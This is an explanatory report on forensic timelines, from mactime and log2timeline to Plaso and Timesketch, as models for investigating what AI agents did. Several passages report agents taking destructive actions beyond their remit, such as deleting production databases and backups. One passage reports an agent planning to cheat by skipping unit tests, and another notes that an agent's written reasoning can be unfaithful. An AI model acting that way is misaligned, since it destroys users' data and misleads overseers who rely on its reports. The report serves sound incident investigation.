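# Forensic timelines and security event timelines as models for reviewing what AI agents did

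## What an investigator and a reviewer of an agent run each need to establish

Digital forensics is the recovery and interpretation of evidence from computers, phones and other devices. A standard product is the timeline, a chronological list of what software and its users did on one or more machines. Investigators build timelines for courts and employers, and security teams build them to work out how far an intruder got. By 2026, some intruders under investigation were AI agents, programs in which a language model acts on computers with little supervision.

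Digital Corpora's training exercise *2009 M57-Jean* shows the problem in its classic form. A spreadsheet with the names and salaries of a start-up's key employees appears in the comments section of a competitor's website. The spreadsheet existed only on the laptop of a senior executive, Jean, who says she doesn't know how it got out and that somebody must have hacked her. Students get a copy of her disk and have to determine whether she is telling the truth. According to Bajpai's *Forensics investigation of document exfiltration involving spear phishing*, Jean claims that the company's president, Alison Smith, asked for the data, and Smith denies both asking for it and receiving it.

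Suppose a company leaves an AI agent running unattended overnight to clean up unused cloud servers. In the morning the customer database is gone, but the agent's last message reports success. In a real case reported by Fortune (2026), the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a new website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when he realised that the agent had begun to destroy the site's live environment, including a database that held years of course data. Grigorev was working with the agent at the time, which makes his case easier to reconstruct than an unattended run would be.

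The same five questions arise for Jean's laptop and for the overnight run:

1. What happened?
2. In what order?
3. Who or what caused it?
4. What did it change?
5. What is missing from the records?

Forensics courses ask students versions of these questions. Portland State University's *Final Project Digital Forensics* uses a larger case at Jean's company. It asks who owned certain files and what evidence confirms or refutes that, how an office computer ended up for sale second-hand, who took part, and whether anyone tried to hide it.

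### What happened, and in what order

Investigators rarely see the act itself, so they work backwards from the final state of a disk. Du, Hargreaves and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of artificial intelligence in digital forensics, describe event reconstruction as converting the state of digital objects "into the events that caused the state". Sometimes investigators can establish only that an event occurred, but with usable times they can also establish when.

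Investigators build timelines from artefacts. *GenDFIR* (2024), a paper on automating timeline analysis with language models, notes that the literature has no formal or precise definition of "artefact", and that practitioners tend to use it for any relevant data they extract from a device. For timelines, it is more useful to define an artefact narrowly, as a trace that software leaves as a by-product of running. For example, a browser keeps a history so that its user can find a page again, and an investigator can use that history as evidence of a visit. A log is a file to which a program adds an entry whenever something happens that its developers chose to record, and each entry is an artefact.

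Many artefacts carry a timestamp, a date and time supplied by a clock. File systems record when a file was created and last changed or opened. Du and colleagues add the times inside databases, event logs and the Windows Registry, where Windows keeps its settings. An event is one timestamped row in a timeline, derived from an artefact. Actions and events do not correspond one to one. When a user opens a document on Windows, the system changes registry entries, shortcut files and lists of recent items, so one double-click can appear as several rows that the investigator has to recognise as a single action.

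Rows from different machines need a common time standard, usually coordinated universal time (UTC), before anyone can sort them correctly. Suppose a laptop set to Berlin summer time, two hours ahead of UTC, stamps an outgoing message 09:40, and a mail server set to UTC stamps its arrival 07:41. The message took a minute to arrive, but without conversion it seems to have arrived almost two hours before it was sent.

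Both need to establish the order of events, because much of the argument about causes depends on it. If the spreadsheet left Jean's laptop before any message asking for it arrived, no such message prompted the leak. In the overnight run, the reviewer needs to know whether the agent had read the list of live servers before it deleted the database. If it had, the model failed to use the list correctly. Otherwise, the fault may lie with whoever left the list out of its instructions.

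### What it changed, and who or what caused it

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) defines an AI agent as a computational entity that perceives its environment, reasons about what it observes and acts towards explicit goals with limited human oversight. In practice, this means a language model running in a loop with tools. The program that runs the loop, called the harness, sends the model its instructions and the context so far. The model returns text, which may include a tool call, a structured request to do something such as run a shell command or read a file. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns no tool call or the harness ends the run. The transcript is the harness's record of the inputs, tool calls, results and, if the harness keeps it, the model's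 reasoning text.

A transcript alone does not establish what changed in the world. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which it defines as the final state of the environment. An agent can end its run with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the booking database contains a reservation. Likewise, someone has to check the servers to verify the overnight run's report of success.

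A sandbox, a closed-off environment that lets a program run without touching the rest of the machine, can limit how widely they have to look. OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant that Gruber and Hilgert examined, can run shell commands in containers with a read-only root file system and no network access. If the sandbox held, the reviewer only has to search for changes inside it. The reviewer has to check that it held, because an agent that got out would leave its most important effects elsewhere. Other agents work without such limits. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites one with remote access to its user's machine that modified the system until the computer was unusable.

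Attribution means deciding which person, program or agent caused an event. Bajpai's title identifies Jean's case as spear phishing, the use of a fraudulent message written for one particular victim. An investigator who correctly traced the spreadsheet to Jean's laptop and stopped there could still have blamed the wrong person.

For agents, Gruber and Hilgert focus on the gap between what the agent did and what the user requested, knew or intended. They propose sorting each action into one of four classes: the user directly instructed it, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent initiated it, or the evidence is inconclusive. The last class is useful because a reviewer with an incomplete record would otherwise be tempted to guess.

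Even a correct label may not identify the cause. According to Fortune, the root of Grigorev's loss was a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev started earlier. He had wanted a second project to share part of the first project's network to save money, and he called that his first mistake. Both accounts can be true, and it is also true that software then erased a production system.

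Ezell and colleagues borrow from accident investigation in aviation and other safety-critical fields and treat such an incident as a chain of causes. They look for system factors, such as training data or the harness's code; contextual factors, such as an unclear task or a tool with excessive access; and cognitive errors, where the agent failed to notice, understand, decide or execute properly. Under this scheme, Grigorev's laptop setup would count as a contextual factor. They use "cognitive" to label observable failures and say it does not imply a human-like mental state. The scheme generates hypotheses, and an investigator still needs the records to determine which is right in a given case.

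### Why one record rarely suffices

The *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (Kent and Souppaya, 2006), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why an organisation's logs are difficult to combine. The logs sit on many machines and differ in format. For efficiency, each source often records only the details considered most important, so two logs of the same activity may have no value in common to link them. Each machine also typically stamps entries using its own internal clock, and if that clock is wrong, its timestamps will be wrong too. NIST lists the 2006 guide as final and an October 2023 revision as a draft.

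These problems can occur together. For example, a company's login server might record that the account "jsmith" signed in at 02:14, while a file server records that the network address 10.0.0.7 downloaded 400 files at 02:11. Neither log alone shows whether jsmith downloaded the files. The two entries share neither a username nor an address, so the investigator needs a further record, perhaps from the system that assigns network addresses, that ties the account's machine to 10.0.0.7. The investigator must also explain why the download was recorded three minutes before the sign-in. The file server's clock may have been at least three minutes slow, or somebody may already have been signed in.

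Investigators commonly address this by merging the records. They convert them to common fields and one time standard, which is called normalisation, and sort them into a single chronological list, the super-timeline. *Automated Artefact Relevancy Determination from Artefact Metadata and Associated Timeline Events* (2020) describes the advantage of the combined list as providing general information instead of isolated details. In the example, merging would put the two entries next to each other and make the three-minute discrepancy visible, but it would not supply the missing link between the account and the address.

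The fifth question is about coverage, the share of the relevant activity that the available records contain. Investigators have to estimate it because they can't see what is missing. In Jean's case, the student has one disk image. The student might solve the case faster with logs from the mail provider and the competitor's website, but doesn't have them. An agent's log can have similar gaps. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose activity log consists of screenshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session.

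An empty stretch in a timeline can mean either that nothing happened or that nothing recorded it. *A complete formalized knowledge representation model for advanced digital forensics timeline analysis* (2019) states that event reconstruction needs evidence for each conclusion. To conclude that nothing happened, then, the investigator has to know that some source was running at the time and would have recorded the activity if it had occurred.

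### Where an agent run differs from an intrusion

An intruder leaves traces by accident, in records kept for other purposes, such as the list of recently opened files. An intruder who knows about these records may wipe them. Much of the skill in forensics lies in knowing which traces exist, what they mean and how long they last. An agent, by contrast, usually runs inside a program that its developers built to record it. The reviewer of the overnight run can therefore often start with a transcript that lists the tool calls in order, while Jean's investigator starts with a disk full of unrelated files.

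This advantage is real but easy to overrate, because a harness records only what passes through it. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the transcript will contain the command and whatever text came back, but it will show the files the script touched and the machines it contacted only if the script printed them. Like any software, the script leaves traces on those systems as by-products, so the older methods become relevant again. The harness's developers also decided what was useful to keep, and they may have had debugging or billing in mind rather than an inquiry after a disaster.

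The other difference is that an agent may write down its reasons. Malware doesn't record why it took one path over another, and investigators are used to inferring intent from file times. A language model often produces reasoning text before it acts, and Gruber and Hilgert find no direct analogue for these traces in traditional, rule-based software. The traces may show how the agent interpreted a request, which alternatives it considered and why it chose a particular tool. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning text showed a strategy to cheat by skipping unit tests.

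The reasoning in the transcript may be a summary that the model's provider chose to release, as Gruber and Hilgert observed with current models. Ezell and colleagues add that written reasoning is not always faithful to the process that produced the action. A reviewer can therefore use the reasoning as a lead to check against the tool calls and their effects, but not as a reliable account of why the agent acted.

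Actual "confessions" deserve still less weight. According to Notebookcheck, an agent in the coding program Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the production database and all backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. It then produced text admitting that it had broken every safety rule in its instructions. The admission may be accurate, and a reviewer could check it against the instructions, but it is a later account of the deletion rather than a record made during it. Reasoning text from before the deletion would be better evidence of what led to it, with the limits just described.

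### When a practice carries over

Because of these differences, a method with a long record in forensics may not work on agents. A method carries over if it answers the same question about an agent run as it does about an ordinary machine, and if somebody has tried it on an agent run.

Recovering deleted files from the disk of Jean's laptop helps to establish what happened, because a deleted message may survive in space that the system has not yet reused. If an agent ran in a temporary container that the harness destroyed at the end, there may be no disk to examine. The reviewer would still need to establish what happened, but could not do it by recovering files. Checking a machine's clock against an outside reference looks more promising. It helps establish the order of events whether a person or an agent caused them, so it seems to meet the first condition.

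The second condition is needed because practices in this area can easily seem plausible before anyone has tried them. Agents can act faster than people and many copies can run at once, and either of these may break a method that works on one laptop. A practice that has worked well on ordinary machines therefore remains a proposal until someone tries it on an agent run. That trial can be a laboratory experiment or the investigation of a live incident. An incident is the harder test because nobody arranged the records in advance. Some practices will pass only after changes, and others will fail.

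## From file times to the super-timeline, 1999 to the present Plaso

The super-timeline grew out of a much shorter list that contained only file times. Guðjónsson (2010), in *Mastering the Super Timeline With log2timeline*, traces that list to The Coroner's Toolkit, a collection of programs that Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released in 1999. One program, grave-robber, went through a file system and saved each file's timestamps. Another, mactime, printed them in order for any period the investigator chose, such as 10 p.m. to 3 a.m. the previous night.

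### What the file times mean

The "mac" in mactime stands for three timestamps that Unix systems keep for every file. Farmer and Venema, in *Forensic discovery with MACtimes*, an excerpt from their book, define them roughly like this:

- mtime (modified): the last time the file's contents changed.
- atime (accessed): the last time something read the file. Running a program counts, because the system has to read a program before it can execute it.
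- ctime (changed): the last time the contents changed, or the information about the file, such as its owner or permissions.

Windows also records a creation time, which forensic tools label B for "birth", giving the abbreviation MACB. It is easy to misread the c in ctime as "creation", a mistake Forensics Wiki's *Mac times* warns against. Farmer paired ctime with Windows' creation time in *What Are MACtimes?*, a 2000 article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, but the later book lists the two separately.

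A single file time rarely means much, but several close together can. Farmer's article describes a Linux machine on which the compiler, its helper programs and two files that describe the format of the login records all received new access times within a second or two, at about a quarter past midnight. The machine had no record of any login that night. Farmer concluded that somebody had probably broken in and compiled a program to erase their traces from the login records. He added that the pattern would be much harder to spot on a developer's machine, where the compiler runs all day.

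In December 2000 Rob Lee, an instructor at the security training company SANS, demonstrated mac_daddy.pl, a script he had based on mactime. Brian Carrier then developed the toolkit's programs further as part of The Sleuth Kit, a set of free forensic tools, and in the manual page he credits both Farmer's version and Lee's. These tools pass file times to one another in a plain text list called a body file. Carrier's programs can fill a body file directly from a copy of a disk and can include times left over from deleted files.

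### Why a field with one value loses history

Each of these times records only the *last* time something happened. If an employee opens a salary spreadsheet on Monday to copy it, and a virus scanner reads it on Tuesday, the file's access time becomes Tuesday's and the file times no longer show Monday's access. Farmer wrote that a program could run a thousand times and the investigator would see evidence of one run.

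Investigators can themselves destroy file times, which the toolkit's instructions, available as Debian's *mac.README*, call "as robust as limp celery". Farmer and Venema reproduce a listing from a break-in of July 2001, in which somebody with full control of the machine unpacked an archive under the directory for manual pages. The archive's name suggested a replacement for the program that handles remote logins. The listing has no access times because an administrator had copied every file for safekeeping before anyone collected the times, and reading a file to copy it overwrites its access time.

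Some history survives in file system journals. Many file systems write each change to a journal before they carry it out, so that they can recover quickly after a crash. Farmer and Venema used one such journal to recover a scheduled maintenance job's repeated accesses to the same files, ten minutes apart, more than 24 hours after the event. The system had added a new journal entry for each access, whereas each run had overwritten the previous access time stored with the file itself. But that journal had a fixed size of 32 megabytes, and on a busy machine new entries soon replace the old ones.

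Logs and application databases also add entries, and many keep them for months, so they are an obvious place to look for the missing history.

### The case for adding what is inside the files

Guðjónsson made that case in 2010 in a paper he wrote for a SANS certification. On his log2timeline project page, he credits Lee with the idea of a single tool that would put many kinds of artefact into one timeline.

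His first complaint was that ordinary use makes file times unreliable. Antivirus scans can reset access times across a whole disk. Windows Vista and Windows 7 didn't update access times by default, to improve speed, and Linux users could turn the updates off with one option. By 2010, the access time, one of the three classic file times, was often missing or meaningless.

File times also lack context. A Linux machine writes to its main system log constantly, so the log's modification time shows only that the machine was on. The investigator needs the entries inside the log, each of which has its own time. The same is true of a browser's history or the Windows Registry. A Word document can also contain the time somebody last printed it, which no file system records.

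The third problem was forgery. Free programs such as timestomp can set a Windows file's times to any value. Guðjónsson argued that merging many sources makes forgery easier to notice, especially if some come from a firewall or proxy server that the suspect could not reach. His argument is good for outside records but weaker for records on the same machine, since, as he also notes, intruders can inject false entries into logs.

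He acknowledged that he had little data to show that super-timelines save time. The one result he cites is from Olsson and Boldt's test of their own tool, CyberForensics TimeLab. Their subjects solved an invented case in 14 minutes with TimeLab and in 45 minutes with a well-known commercial program. The case concerned behaviour in one period, which suits a timeline, and the tool also drew the events on screen, so it's hard to tell how much of the time saved came from merging the sources.

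### How log2timeline worked

Several people had already written scripts that each extracted times from one kind of file, but investigators had to learn the options of every script and find the right files by hand. Guðjónsson wrote log2timeline, a Perl framework, to solve this. It separated reading from writing. Each input module read one artefact format into a common record, and each output module wrote that record in one format, so a new input module worked with every existing output format.

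Each input module, which this report calls a parser, checked that the file had the expected structure, opened and prepared it, looked for the next entry, and turned that entry into a record with a time, a description and a source. The main program then applied any clock correction the investigator had supplied and passed the record to the output module.

Converting times to a common format took work because even a single program could store them in different ways. Google Chrome, for example, kept its history in one database but recorded page visits as microseconds since the start of 1601 and downloads as seconds since the start of 1970. Log2timeline converted everything to the latter, in UTC. Some Windows files contained local times with no time zone, so the investigator had to supply it. Lee's tutorial for SANS calls this a "critical failure point". If an investigator enters Eastern Standard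 Time without daylight saving for a New York laptop, those local times will be an hour off in summer.

A companion program, timescanner, automated the search. The investigator gave it a folder, usually the top of a suspect's disk, and it tested every file and subfolder against every input module. A module that recognised a file extracted its entries. The structure check had to be fast because it ran on thousands of files for dozens of modules. It also had to be strict, because a module that tried to read the wrong kind of file could crash the whole scan.

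Version 0.50, the one in the paper, had 26 input modules. Forensics Wiki's *Log2timeline* lists 31 for a test build from August 2010, including ones for browser histories, Windows event logs, firewall logs and captured network traffic.

The old body file fitted this wider range badly. It had slots for four file times (modification, access, change and birth), and a visit to a web page is none of these. Log2timeline's modules put the visit time in all four slots. Readers had to work out what the time meant from the accompanying text, so Guðjónsson's common record included a short label for it, such as "Last Written".

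Lee's tutorial uses the disk image from Jean's case. At the end, he congratulates the reader on creating a first super-timeline and adds, "now you get to analyze thousands of entries! (Wha???)".

### Plaso, from disk image to sorted list

Guðjónsson's project later replaced the Perl program with Plaso, a new engine written in Python. The name stands for the Icelandic "Plaso Langar Að Safna Öllu", which its documentation loosely translates as "super timeline all the things". The command that extracts events is still called log2timeline. The project remains active, and the change log in Plaso's *Output and formatting* has an entry for 3 July 2026.

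An investigator starts by giving Plaso a disk image, a complete copy of a disk in one or more files. The Perl version required the investigator to mount the image first, attaching it to the computer as if it were a drive. Plaso reads the image directly, and its developers now strongly discourage mounting. Plaso prompts the investigator to choose partitions if the disk has several, and to enter a password if it is encrypted. It also offers to include Volume Shadow Copies, the snapshots that Windows keeps of a disk's earlier states. Each snapshot contains the file times as they were when Windows took it, so the snapshots can restore some of the history that file times lose.

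In the next step, which Plaso's *Internals* calls preprocessing, Plaso identifies the operating system on the disk and collects facts that later steps need, such as the machine's name, time zone and user accounts. It also collects the templates for Windows event log messages, because the log often contains only a message number and a few values.

Plaso then uses any parsers the investigator has named. Otherwise, it uses a preset list of parsers for the operating system it has detected, or runs every parser if it can't identify the system. Many parsers have plugins. For example, Chrome and Firefox both store their histories in SQLite, a common database format, so one parser opens the database and a separate plugin for each browser interprets the tables.

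Extraction takes most of the running time. Plaso goes through every file, including files inside archives such as zip, and divides them among several worker processes. The workers run the parsers and can also compute each file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change. In the sample run in Plaso's *Using log2timeline.py*, seven workers went through 18,675 files and other sources on a Windows XP disk and extracted 499,347 events in just under five minutes.

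Plaso saves the events in a storage file, which is an SQLite database. The Perl version wrote an unsorted text file and had nowhere to record how the run had gone. Plaso's storage file also contains the settings, the facts from preprocessing and any warnings about data that a parser couldn't read, so a second investigator can check how the first one made the timeline. But investigators can't read the file directly, and they need another program, psort, to get a readable list.

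Psort reads the events in chronological order and merges duplicates. According to Plaso's documentation, duplicates arise when several of a file's times are identical, when a shadow copy contains the same log entry as the current disk, or when the same document is stored in two places. In one sample run, the output lists 23,157 duplicates removed among 143,960 stored events, but it also lists 143,812 events as included, which is hard to reconcile with that many removals. An investigator can turn off merging to keep every row.

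Psort can also filter events by time range, by a word in their text, or by closeness to a given moment, by default within five minutes either side. A filter on a less common field, such as user name, skips every event that lacks that field. Many events have no user name, so a filter for "joe" may miss much of Joe's activity.

Finally, psort exports the list. Plaso's dozen output options include spreadsheets, JSON for other programs, and direct transfer to Timesketch, a web application where several analysts can work on one timeline.

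### What an event contains

Plaso splits an event into several linked records to save space, but an exported row brings them together. The most useful fields are these:

- the date and time, in UTC unless the investigator chooses another zone;
- the timestamp description (timestamp_desc), which gives the meaning of that time, for example "Creation Time";
- the source, such as web history or the registry;
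- the message, a readable text that Plaso assembles from the details of the entry;
- the parser, and the plugin if there was one, that produced the event;
- the file from which the event came;
- the machine and user name, where Plaso could determine them;
- tags, which an investigator or an automatic rule can add.

The timestamp description, which beginners tend to skip, can change the meaning of a row. A sample in Plaso's documentation contains Internet Explorer history records for a user called Mr. Evil, dated 20 September 2004. Their description is "Expiration Time", so this is the date after which the browser may discard the records, though it is easily mistaken for the date of a website visit. The folder name in one of the rows contains the dates 25 and 26 August, so that visit probably took place almost four weeks earlier.

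Another sample row is dated 15 May 1999 and has the description "Document Last Printed Time". An automatic rule has tagged it "Document Printed". The file is an installer for an add-on to Windows XP, which Microsoft released in 2001, so nobody printed that installer in 1999. Presumably its makers reused an older file that still contained its print date. Times inside a document can come from an earlier version or another computer, so a machine's timeline can include events that didn't happen on that machine.

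Some events have no time. Plaso's *Scribbles about events* explains that for certain kinds of data Plaso creates a placeholder with the value "Not set" and the description "Not a time". The placeholder's internal timestamp is zero, which corresponds to 1 January 1970, so a row with that date is usually suspect. Plaso also tags events that a parser recovered from deleted or unused parts of a file, or could read only in part.

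### One download in eight rows

The following rows are invented and simplified. They cover one morning on a Windows laptop with one user account, "dana". Somebody using that account downloads an archive, opens it and runs the program inside.

| Time (UTC) | Artefact | What the time means | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:09 | Browser history | Visit time | files.example/rates |
| 10:02:13 | Browser history | Download start time | rates.zip, to dana's Downloads folder |
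| 10:02:13 | File system | Creation time | Downloads\rates.zip |
| 10:02:13 | Shortcut file | Creation time of the target | rates.zip.lnk, pointing to Downloads\rates.zip |
| 10:04:40 | File system | Creation time | Recent\rates.zip.lnk |
| 10:05:02 | File system | Creation time | Downloads\rates\rates.exe |
| 10:05:21 | Event log | Time of entry | New process rates.exe, account dana, started by explorer.exe |
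| 10:05:21 | Prefetch file | Last run time | RATES.EXE, run count 1 |

The visit row proves that the browser recorded the page, but not that anyone chose to go there, since one page can redirect to another. Chrome's history can help here because it also records whether a visit came from a typed address, a link or something else.

The download row shows that the browser began to save a file called rates.zip. It doesn't show whether the download finished or what was in the file. The creation time shows that a file of that name appeared in the Downloads folder. On its own, that time could equally have come from copying the file from a USB stick. But the two rows have the same file name, folder and time to the second, so the download is by far the most likely explanation.

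The shortcut row in this table is easy to misread. When a user opens a file, Windows usually makes a shortcut to it in a folder called Recent and copies the file's creation time into the shortcut. Plaso sorts the event by that copied time, so a reader could wrongly conclude that somebody opened the archive at 10:02:13, the second it arrived. The row shows only that the shortcut's target had that creation time, which would still be useful if someone had since deleted the archive.

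The shortcut file's own creation time, 10:04:40, is better evidence of the opening. It indicates that somebody first opened the archive from that account at about that time. It doesn't show how long they looked at it, and a later opening would normally update the same shortcut instead of adding a new one.

The creation of rates.exe twenty-two seconds later suggests that somebody unpacked the archive, but doesn't prove that the program came from it. An investigator who still has the archive can check by comparing the hash of rates.exe with the hash of the copy inside the archive.

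Two rows are evidence that the program ran. The event log entry links it to the account dana and to explorer.exe, the Windows desktop and file manager, which is consistent with a double-click. The entry doesn't show who was at the keyboard, and it exists only because an administrator had turned on logging of new processes. The prefetch row is separate evidence that a program called RATES.EXE ran, because Windows writes prefetch files for a different purpose, to make programs start faster, but it doesn't include an account name.

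So the evidence is fairly strong for the download and the run, and a little weaker for the opening. No row shows what the program did. To find out, the investigator would have to look at what followed 10:05:21, and perhaps at the program itself. The rows also don't identify a human being. All eight could look exactly the same if an AI agent had been operating the desktop through Dana's account.

### What a full timeline still lacks

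If Plaso has no parser for a format, the contents of files in that format never reach the timeline. One parser lists the file times of everything on the disk, so the files themselves usually still appear, which can make the gap harder to notice. The warnings in the storage file don't help much, because they come from parsers that had problems reading a file, and here no parser recognised the file. The contents of an AI agent's transcript would be missing in the same way unless somebody had written a plugin for that harness's format.

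Parsers can also go missing between versions. When Plaso replaced the Perl program, Guðjónsson's project page warned that some old modules might never be ported, since their authors had written them for one particular investigation. A parser also doesn't run if it is outside the chosen preset, even if the disk contains files it could read. *Plaso*, a set of Portland State University course notes, recommends checking how many events each parser produced before reading any of them. A count of zero may mean that the disk has none of the artefacts that parser reads, or that the parser failed.

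Plaso's coverage has still grown. By December 2022, according to Forensics Wiki, it could read activity logs from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as files from ordinary computers.

Plaso deliberately produces many rows for one act. Its developers distinguish events as the source recorded them from events at the level of the system or the user, such as "Dana ran a program". The parsers stay as close to the source as possible and leave the higher levels to later analysis. This keeps interpretation out of extraction, so an investigator who distrusts a conclusion can go back to the underlying rows. It also means that somebody has to combine the rows. For example, Plaso doesn't yet support events with a duration, so a program that ran for an hour may appear as one row for its start and another for its end, with thousands of unrelated rows in between.

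Guðjónsson described the relevant entries in a timeline as a few straws in a very large haystack, and timelines have grown since. Portland State University estimates that a full Windows image produces two to ten million events. Reading two million at one row per second, without a break, would take 23 days.

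## How investigators get from millions of rows to an account

As the super-timeline caught on, investigators complained that it held everything and was hard to read. GIAC's *Computer Forensic Timeline Analysis with Tapestry* praises log2timeline but warns that the amount of information it extracts can overwhelm the examiner. Most other tools either collected events or presented them, and few helped the examiner manage events between those two steps. Even Lee, in a SANS article, described analysts staring glassy-eyed at the screen.

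*Timeline2GUI* (Debinski, Mohan and Breitinger, 2019) reports that investigators commonly exported the timeline from Plaso as a spreadsheet and loaded it into an Excel template that coloured certain rows. An Excel sheet holds just over a million rows, so larger timelines don't fit. Investigators therefore need ways to avoid reading most of the rows, and every such method risks skipping one that matters.

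### Starting from one event

Lee warns that a super-timeline can be overwhelming without a good starting point. Investigators call this starting point a pivot point. It is an event they already know matters, and they search backwards and forwards in time from it. It usually comes from outside the timeline, for example from an antivirus alert or the date a stolen document appeared online. In Jean's case the obvious pivot is the spreadsheet, because the investigator knows about it before opening the timeline.

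Somebody downloaded rates.zip on Dana's laptop and ran the program inside. Suppose the company's firewall reports that the laptop contacted a suspicious server at 10:05:50. The investigator reads the timeline backwards from that moment. rates.exe started 29 seconds earlier, its file appeared 19 seconds before that, and the download began about three minutes before the alert. The investigator then reads forwards from 10:05:50 to see what else changed, and perhaps finds a new scheduled task that restarts the program every morning.

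A time window keeps this manageable. If two million events were spread evenly over a year, psort's default ten-minute window would contain about 38. But real events bunch together, and a Windows update running during that window could add thousands.

The window can also exclude the cause. If an intruder had stolen Dana's password three weeks earlier, the ten minutes around the alert would show only the last stage of the intrusion. Investigators therefore use what they find as new pivots, searching the whole timeline for the server's address, the program's hash and the name of the scheduled task. If they found an earlier connection to the same server, they would move the start of the account back and open a new window around that connection.

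### Building a smaller timeline

Investigators can also leave out most of the rows from the start. Harlan Carvey, a forensic investigator who blogs about Windows evidence, argued in 2011 that "there are times when you don't want (or need) a super timeline". Debinski and colleagues explain that he uses "micro timeline" for one built from a few sources, and "nano" or "mini timeline" for one built from a single log. These are quicker to make and easier to read. An AI agent's transcript is already close to a nano timeline.

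In the first of two examples in Lee's article, somebody may have attacked a web server, but the investigator doesn't know when. Lee takes only the file system's times, the web server's logs and the Windows event logs, then limits the list to about five weeks. He reasons that an attack through the web would appear in those three places. This is sensible, but it assumes that the attack came through the web. If the attacker was an employee sitting at the machine, the browser history and registry would matter more, and the investigator has left both out.

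The second example recovers some of the history that single-value fields lose. Windows XP regularly made restore points, which included copies of each user's part of the registry. Each copy records when the user had last run a given program. By extracting only those records from all the restore points, Lee could list the last run of Internet Explorer as of each restore point. The current registry would have given him only the latest run. Here the small timeline is better than a large one that left out the restore points.

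Carvey has also used small timelines to learn what an action normally leaves behind. In *USB device redux with timelines* (2022), he limited his sources to show which registry entries and event log records appear together when somebody connects a USB device. He calls such a group an "artifact constellation". Windows had even kept a record of an old iPod that he had plugged in and then thought little about. An investigator can add further sources to a constellation. For example, opening a file on a USB stick creates a shortcut that points to the stick's drive letter.

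An investigator can use a constellation to identify which rows belong to one action and, when only one of them has turned up, to work out which others to look for.

### Marking rows and hiding them

Investigators usually mark the rows that look useful in a large timeline. Timeline2GUI, a program by Debinski and colleagues, uses the colours from the Excel template, including red for a program that ran, yellow for web activity, blue for an external device and magenta for a deleted file. Its reduced view shows only the coloured rows, and the investigator can jump from there to the full list. The colours come from rules about the text of each row, so an action is missing from the reduced view if its row matches no rule.

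Hiding familiar files is more drastic. NIST maintains the National Software Reference Library, a list of hashes for files in common operating systems and programs, which investigators can use to set aside files that are probably harmless. Sleuth Kit's *Autopsy User Documentation 4.4* describes a filter that does this in Autopsy, a free forensic program. The filter hides files with known hashes everywhere in the timeline tool except in a histogram, which still counts every event.

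In Farmer's break-in, the evidence was mostly access times on the compiler and its helper programs, which are ordinary files that would be on such a list. With the filter on, an investigator could have seen a burst of activity in the histogram just after midnight but found few rows to explain it. A known hash shows that a file is the standard version, but not who used it or why.

Software can also rank files instead of hiding them. *Automated Artefact Relevancy Determination from Artefact Metadata and Associated Timeline Events* uses Plaso to build a small timeline for each file, then extracts features such as the number of changes, the time of day and the presence of certain words. A model trained on files that earlier investigations classed as relevant or harmless scores each unknown file, and the investigator starts with the highest score. The researchers tested this on three scenarios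 they made themselves, because privacy rules kept them from using real disks. Ranking leaves every file available, but a file unlike any in earlier cases could end up at the bottom of the list, which a busy investigator may never reach.

### Sharing the work in Timesketch

Marks in one person's spreadsheet are of little use to a team. Plaso can export a timeline to Timesketch, an open-source web application that keeps the events and the marks in one shared place.

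An investigation in Timesketch is called a sketch. For the incident on Dana's laptop, the team would create one sketch and add a timeline from the laptop, another from the firewall and perhaps a third from the file server. Everyone can then search all the timelines at once. An analyst can name and save a useful search, such as one for all rows that mention the suspicious server, for colleagues to open.

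Analysts can also annotate individual rows. For example, they can star the row that records the start of rates.exe, tag it and attach a comment such as "hash matches the copy in rates.zip". A colleague who reaches the row later sees the comment and doesn't have to repeat the check.

Analysers do some of the marking automatically. They are small programs that go through a timeline and add tags or extra fields. One picks out what people typed into search engines, and another looks for web domains that resemble well-known ones, a common trick in phishing. Newer versions can also pass events to a language model. An analyser's tag is best treated as a candidate pivot, since many harmless domains look like other domains.

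The team writes its account in a story, a document inside the sketch. An analyst might write "Only Dana's laptop contacted the server" and put the saved search directly below it. A reader who doubts the sentence can open the search and look at the rows. In an ordinary report, the reader would have to trust the writer or find the rows again.

The link makes a claim easier to check, but the claim may still be wrong. The linked search may return rows from one laptop because only one was involved, or because the team never collected logs from the others. A story is most convincing when its writer also explains which machines the sketch covers.

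Debinski and colleagues tried Timesketch in 2018. They couldn't install it on Windows but succeeded on a Mac, and found that it loaded large spreadsheets slowly. They liked its time filters and charts, and concluded that it could do more than their own program. Their complaints are about a version that is now eight years old, and they were promoting a competitor.

### Rules that turn many rows into one

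Investigators still have to recognise that several rows describe one action. Hargreaves and Patterson (2012) tried to automate this. They used the term "low-level events" for the rows that a parser extracts, such as one recording a change to a registry key. Their program searches these events for patterns and produces "high-level events", such as the connection of a USB stick.

In Patterson and Hargreaves, in *The Potential for Cross-Drive Analysis Using Automated Digital Forensic Timelines*, the USB example combines one entry from the Windows setup log with several from the registry. A simplified rule for it might work as follows, with invented details:

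1. Search for an entry in the setup log that records the installation of a USB storage device. This is the trigger. Suppose there is one at 14:20:07, with the serial number 4C53.
2. Look for the registry key in which Windows keeps details of USB storage devices, with the same serial number and a last-written time at or after 14:20:07.
3. Look for a second registry entry that links that device to a drive letter.
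4. Create the high-level event "USB device connected", with the time 14:20:07 and the serial number.
5. Attach the matching rows as supporting evidence, and record any expected row that was missing or had the wrong time as contradicting evidence.

The rule has to allow for a later time in step 2 because the key stores only one value, and reconnecting the stick may update it. An earlier time would be odd. It might mean that somebody changed the clock, or that the investigator entered the wrong time zone for the setup log, which Windows XP records in local time.

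The investigator needs to see the contradicting evidence, which is easy to leave out because the program could produce an event whenever it found enough matches. If the setup log records a USB stick but the registry has no trace of it, somebody may have run a program that clears USB records from the registry and forgotten the log.

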